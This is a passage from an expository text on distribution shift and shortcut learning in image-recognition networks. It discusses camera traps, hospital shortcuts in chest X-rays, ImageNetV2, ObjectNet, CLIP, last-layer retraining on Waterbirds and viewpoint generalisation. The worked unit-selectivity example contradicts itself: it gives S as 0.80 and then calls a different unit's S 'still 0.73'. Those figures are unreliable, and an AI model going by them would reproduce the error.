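Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) suggest in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that the algorithms of the time relied mostly on rote pattern matching and hadn't formed "visual concepts" that carry over to unfamiliar situations. If that is right, agreement between networks is less interesting than it seems, because two networks might agree only because both learned the same quirks of ImageNet.

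### Animals at new camera sites

Beery and colleagues tested networks on pictures from camera traps. Biologists leave these fixed cameras in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. Each camera records almost the same background every time, so a network can learn which animals usually appear in front of which rocks and bushes, which doesn't help at a new site.

The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They further trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures from ten of the sites. They tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

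| Pictures | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The familiar and new sites had a similar mix of species overall, so the mix probably doesn't explain the extra errors at new sites. The background explains only part of them. Cropping the images removed most of the background and halved the error rate at new sites, but that rate was still more than twice the rate at familiar sites. Lighting, camera angle and type of flash also varied between sites. Even so, the network correctly identified about 80% of the cropped animals at new sites, and it would have done far worse if it had learned only the background.

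Researchers still use camera traps for this kind of test. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a recognition method on pictures from the Southwest and the Serengeti, so the landscape changes as well as the site.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

With chest X-rays, researchers could identify one of the signals that failed. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

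| Source of training X-rays | New X-rays from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 exaggerates the advantage of the network trained on both sources over the other two, because pneumonia was much more common in one source. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Scoring every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both sources scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, about the same as the networks trained on one source.

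Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. A signal like this is a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training images but not in general.

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit the shortcut by setting the rates of pneumonia themselves, using 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% in both groups, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because the collection there had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the large rise on the training sources is much better evidence that the network used the shortcut.

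Differences in labeling, rather than what the networks learned, may explain some of the drop in performance between hospitals. Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used. A network that detected pneumonia equally well everywhere would still have scored differently against these labels than against the others.

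### New photographs of familiar objects

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy fell even on a new test set intended to match the original. The set's 10,000 photographs came from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers selected them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0% and ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%.

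One suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set over the years. The newest networks should then have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. They also tested Fisher vectors, a method from before convolutional networks became standard, and its accuracy fell by 11.0 points, about as much as the networks' did. Harder test images can therefore cause a drop of this size, so an experiment that changes the setting should check that it hasn't also made the images harder.

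To vary the setting of the objects in *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and chose the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation at random. The test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, the accuracy of six networks trained on ImageNet fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. ResNet-152 recognised 29% of the objects. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95%.

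Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera angles and 20 for rotations. Barbu and colleagues report that accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels when they kept only the conditions in which the network did best. Some of this recovery is probably chance, because they picked the best conditions separately for each class, and each class has only about 160 photographs across 50 rotations.

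*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises Barbu and colleagues for giving the networks whole cluttered scenes when the task was to recognise one object. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji found that showing the object by itself removes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. Networks still struggle with unusual poses, however. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks did worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual position. People can also fail to recognise an object when its long axis points towards them or when the rotation hides a telling detail, such as the face of a watch. Some of the errors on ObjectNet may therefore come from photographs that don't show enough of the object.

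### Models trained on pictures from the web

CLIP, a later type of model that learns to match pictures with their captions, recognises sketches, paintings and cartoons much better than networks trained on ImageNet do. But its training pictures come from the web, which is full of such images, so the improvement may not show that its features work outside the training domain.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that CLIP's accuracy on an image depended strongly on how closely the image resembled a training image. Yet CLIP still did well when trained without the pictures most similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that around 11 million sketches, paintings and similar pictures remained in the reduced training set, so CLIP could still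 have learned the styles in the test images.

To remove whole styles, they trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, their term for all such pictures. They ran it on 200 million web pictures and kept only those it classified with high confidence. They then trained the same CLIP model from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures and tested each version on similarly cleaned test sets.

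| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none, and it did no better on photographs than expected. Most of its apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from training data that already included those styles. The ratio between the first two rows was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding more photographs alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

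The same experiments also give some evidence against the argument. An accuracy of 17.8% is low, but far above chance on a test with hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed to train on fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs must therefore have produced something useful for recognizing renditions.

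*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result. CLIP generalises weakly to styles missing from its training set, but it does worse than models trained on the tested classes in the tested style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models that are transformers, but cite earlier work in which architecture mattered much less than training data. Their models trained only on photographs also handled renditions about as badly as ImageNet networks do.

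### Retraining only the readout

There is strong evidence that accuracy falls in new settings, though the size of the fall depends on the test. But lower accuracy doesn't prove that a network failed to detect a feature, because it can detect the feature and give it too little weight in its final answer.

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In its last representation, the value along one direction, $b$, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The value along another, $g$, is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The network classifies the bird as a waterbird if its readout, $b + 2g$, is positive. For a duck in a forest, the readout is 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies the duck as a landbird. It misclassifies every bird on an unusual background, even though $b$ is correct for every bird. Changing the readout to $2b$ would fix these errors without changing any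 other layer. Training might produce a readout like $b + 2g$ if the background were easier to detect than the bird.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this situation with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds have a matching background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the dataset with different percentages of matching backgrounds. They measured each network's accuracy on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it recognised least well, then tested the same networks on birds against plain grey.

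| Training pictures | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of backgrounds match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When every training background matched the bird, the network correctly classified only 38.4% of images in the group it did worst on. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. It had learned to detect the birds, but the unusual backgrounds outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, as in the simple example above.

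They then froze every layer below the readout and trained a new readout on a small set of pictures in which every combination was equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also tested CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst group there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Overall accuracy fell by about four points in both cases, because the shortcut helps with typical pictures.

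These networks had started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned to detect birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied only on the digit and got every picture in the worst group wrong. Even so, a new readout could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. When the bottom half instead showed photographs of cars and trucks, a new readout could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy if the digit had always matched, but it could if the digit was mismatched in 1% of the training pictures.

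Retraining the readout also reduces texture bias, but only partly. Kirichenko and colleagues froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a new readout on the repainted ImageNet. The shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on repainted images. The readout therefore accounts for about a fifth of the difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from the earlier layers. But shape bias can also be low in a network that detects shapes well. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on both repainted and ordinary images, then again on ordinary images alone. Its shape bias was only 20.5%, but it did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 when reused for a task that depends on outlines.

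Readout retraining has practical limits. It needs labelled pictures in which the shortcut fails. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical images it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the new readout remains susceptible to shortcuts. Fixing one shift may also do little for another. A readout that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on objects with random backgrounds handled new backgrounds much better but recognised renditions only slightly better.

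### When the earlier layers are at fault

A retrained readout can use only what the earlier layers provide. Barbu and colleagues retrained the readout of ResNet-152 on part of ObjectNet, and accuracy on the classes shared with ImageNet rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class and to 50% with 64. The increase to 50% recovered roughly half of the accuracy the network had lost. More photographs might have recovered more, but the gains were already slowing, so the earlier layers probably represent objects in odd positions less well than objects in normal ones.

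In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested networks on combinations of object and viewpoint that were missing from the training pictures. For example, a network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side during training. It has then seen both cars and both viewpoints, but never a Thunderbird from the side. The researchers trained networks from scratch and varied how many combinations the training pictures included. They used computer-generated street scenes of five car models, photographs of toy vehicles, and handwritten digits.

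Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on new ones, with the same total number of training pictures. They did slightly worse on the combinations they had trained on, because each now had fewer pictures. The gain on new combinations wasn't just because the extra viewpoints were closer to the missing ones, since accuracy also rose when the researchers added the most similar viewpoints first and then increasingly different ones.

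To find out why, Madan and colleagues scored the units in the last convolutional layer. A unit's selectivity $S$ compares its mean activation for its favourite car with its mean for the others, using the same formula as the selectivity measure for AlexNet units above. Its invariance is

$$I = 1 - \left(\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j\right),$$

where $a_j$ is its mean activation for that car from viewpoint $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score is $\sqrt{S \times I}$.

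If a unit's mean activation for other cars is 0.1 and its activations for a Thunderbird from five viewpoints are 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, then $S$ is 0.80, $I$ is 0.8 and the combined score is 0.80. If a second unit has the same mean for other cars but Thunderbird activations of 1, 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, $S$ is still 0.73, but $I$ is 0, so the combined score is 0. The second unit detects the Thunderbird well from the first three viewpoints and fails on the last two, so a test on only the first three would miss the problem.

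The typical score and accuracy on new combinations both rose with the number of training combinations. This suggests that networks trained on few combinations learn to detect something like "Thunderbird from the front", and develop detectors for the car itself only when the training is varied enough. The evidence is a correlation. It also concerns single units, so several partial detectors together might still identify the car. But if no unit responds to the Thunderbird from the side, a new readout will have much less information to use than in Waterbirds.

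The training task also affected how well networks handled new combinations of car and viewpoint. Networks trained to recognise only the car or only the viewpoint did far better than networks trained to recognise both, even when the single-task networks had an eighth as many units. Both kinds of network learned from the same pictures, so the training pictures alone don't determine how well a network generalises.

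Medical images differ from everyday photographs much more than an unusual view of a car does. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested how much ImageNet training helps a network diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs, where the signs are often tiny red dots. ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.964 starting from random weights and 0.967 starting from ImageNet weights. A simple network with about a twentieth as many weights reached 0.958 either way. With only 5,000 training images, starting from ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.922 to 0.946, but a smaller network's only from 0.936 to 0.939.

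ImageNet features may be useful for retinal photographs even if pretraining on ImageNet brings only a small gain, because a network with enough retinal photographs could learn the same features by itself. Raghu and colleagues therefore compared the layers before and after training on retinal photographs, and found that networks reused ImageNet features mostly in the lowest two layers or groups of layers. Freezing the ImageNet layers and training only a classifier on top gave worse results than adjusting the whole network with just 5,000 retinal images.

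They also found an exception to the most widely accepted case of recurrence, Gabor filters in the first layer. One of their small networks developed none when trained from scratch on retinal images, and lost some of them when it started from ImageNet weights. ResNet-50 kept its Gabor filters, but its first layer barely changed during training whatever weights it started from, so this is weak evidence that the filters are useful for retinal images. The small network's results fit the earlier evidence that edge filters reflect the statistics of everyday photographs, and suggest that not every network that processes images needs them.

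### Recurrence and generality

A feature is general if it still works on images from outside the training domain. These examples show that a feature can be general or recurring without being both.

| | Works outside the training domain | Fails outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs across networks** | Common shapes of depthwise filters | Signs of which hospital took an X-ray |
| **Differs between networks** | Random spatial filters | Memorised random labels |

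The common filter shapes carried over even from sketches to photographs of pets. Most networks can work well with random spatial filters, even though these differ in every network. Such filters can't be specialised for any domain because training never fitted them to one.

The hospital shortcut recurred when Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia rates. They trained four networks on X-rays with unequal rates, two with more pneumonia at Mount Sinai and two with more at NIH. All four beat the balanced network on new X-rays from the training sources but did worse than it in Indiana. More networks trained on such data would probably learn the same shortcut, but that wouldn't make it more useful in a new hospital. Networks also share the invisible signals behind many adversarial examples, and these features easily fail too.

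A network that memorises random labels learns something that can't apply to new images, because the labels have nothing to do with what the images show. Networks that memorise different random labels also differ in their later layers.

Failure in a new setting can therefore show that a feature belongs in the right-hand column of the table, but not which row it belongs in. Mahner and colleagues' universality ranking stayed much the same on ObjectNet, even though accuracy falls steeply there. The two properties may still be related, since networks trained on narrow tasks tended to share fewer similarity dimensions with other networks, and more varied training also made the car detectors more general.

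Networks often rely on signals that predict the answer only in their training domain, and if the training images lack variety, they may never learn signals that work elsewhere. But results on Waterbirds show that a network can fail badly in a new setting and still detect the relevant feature. A fall in accuracy by itself therefore doesn't show that the network hasn't learned the feature, and it is even weaker evidence about whether other networks have learned the same one.
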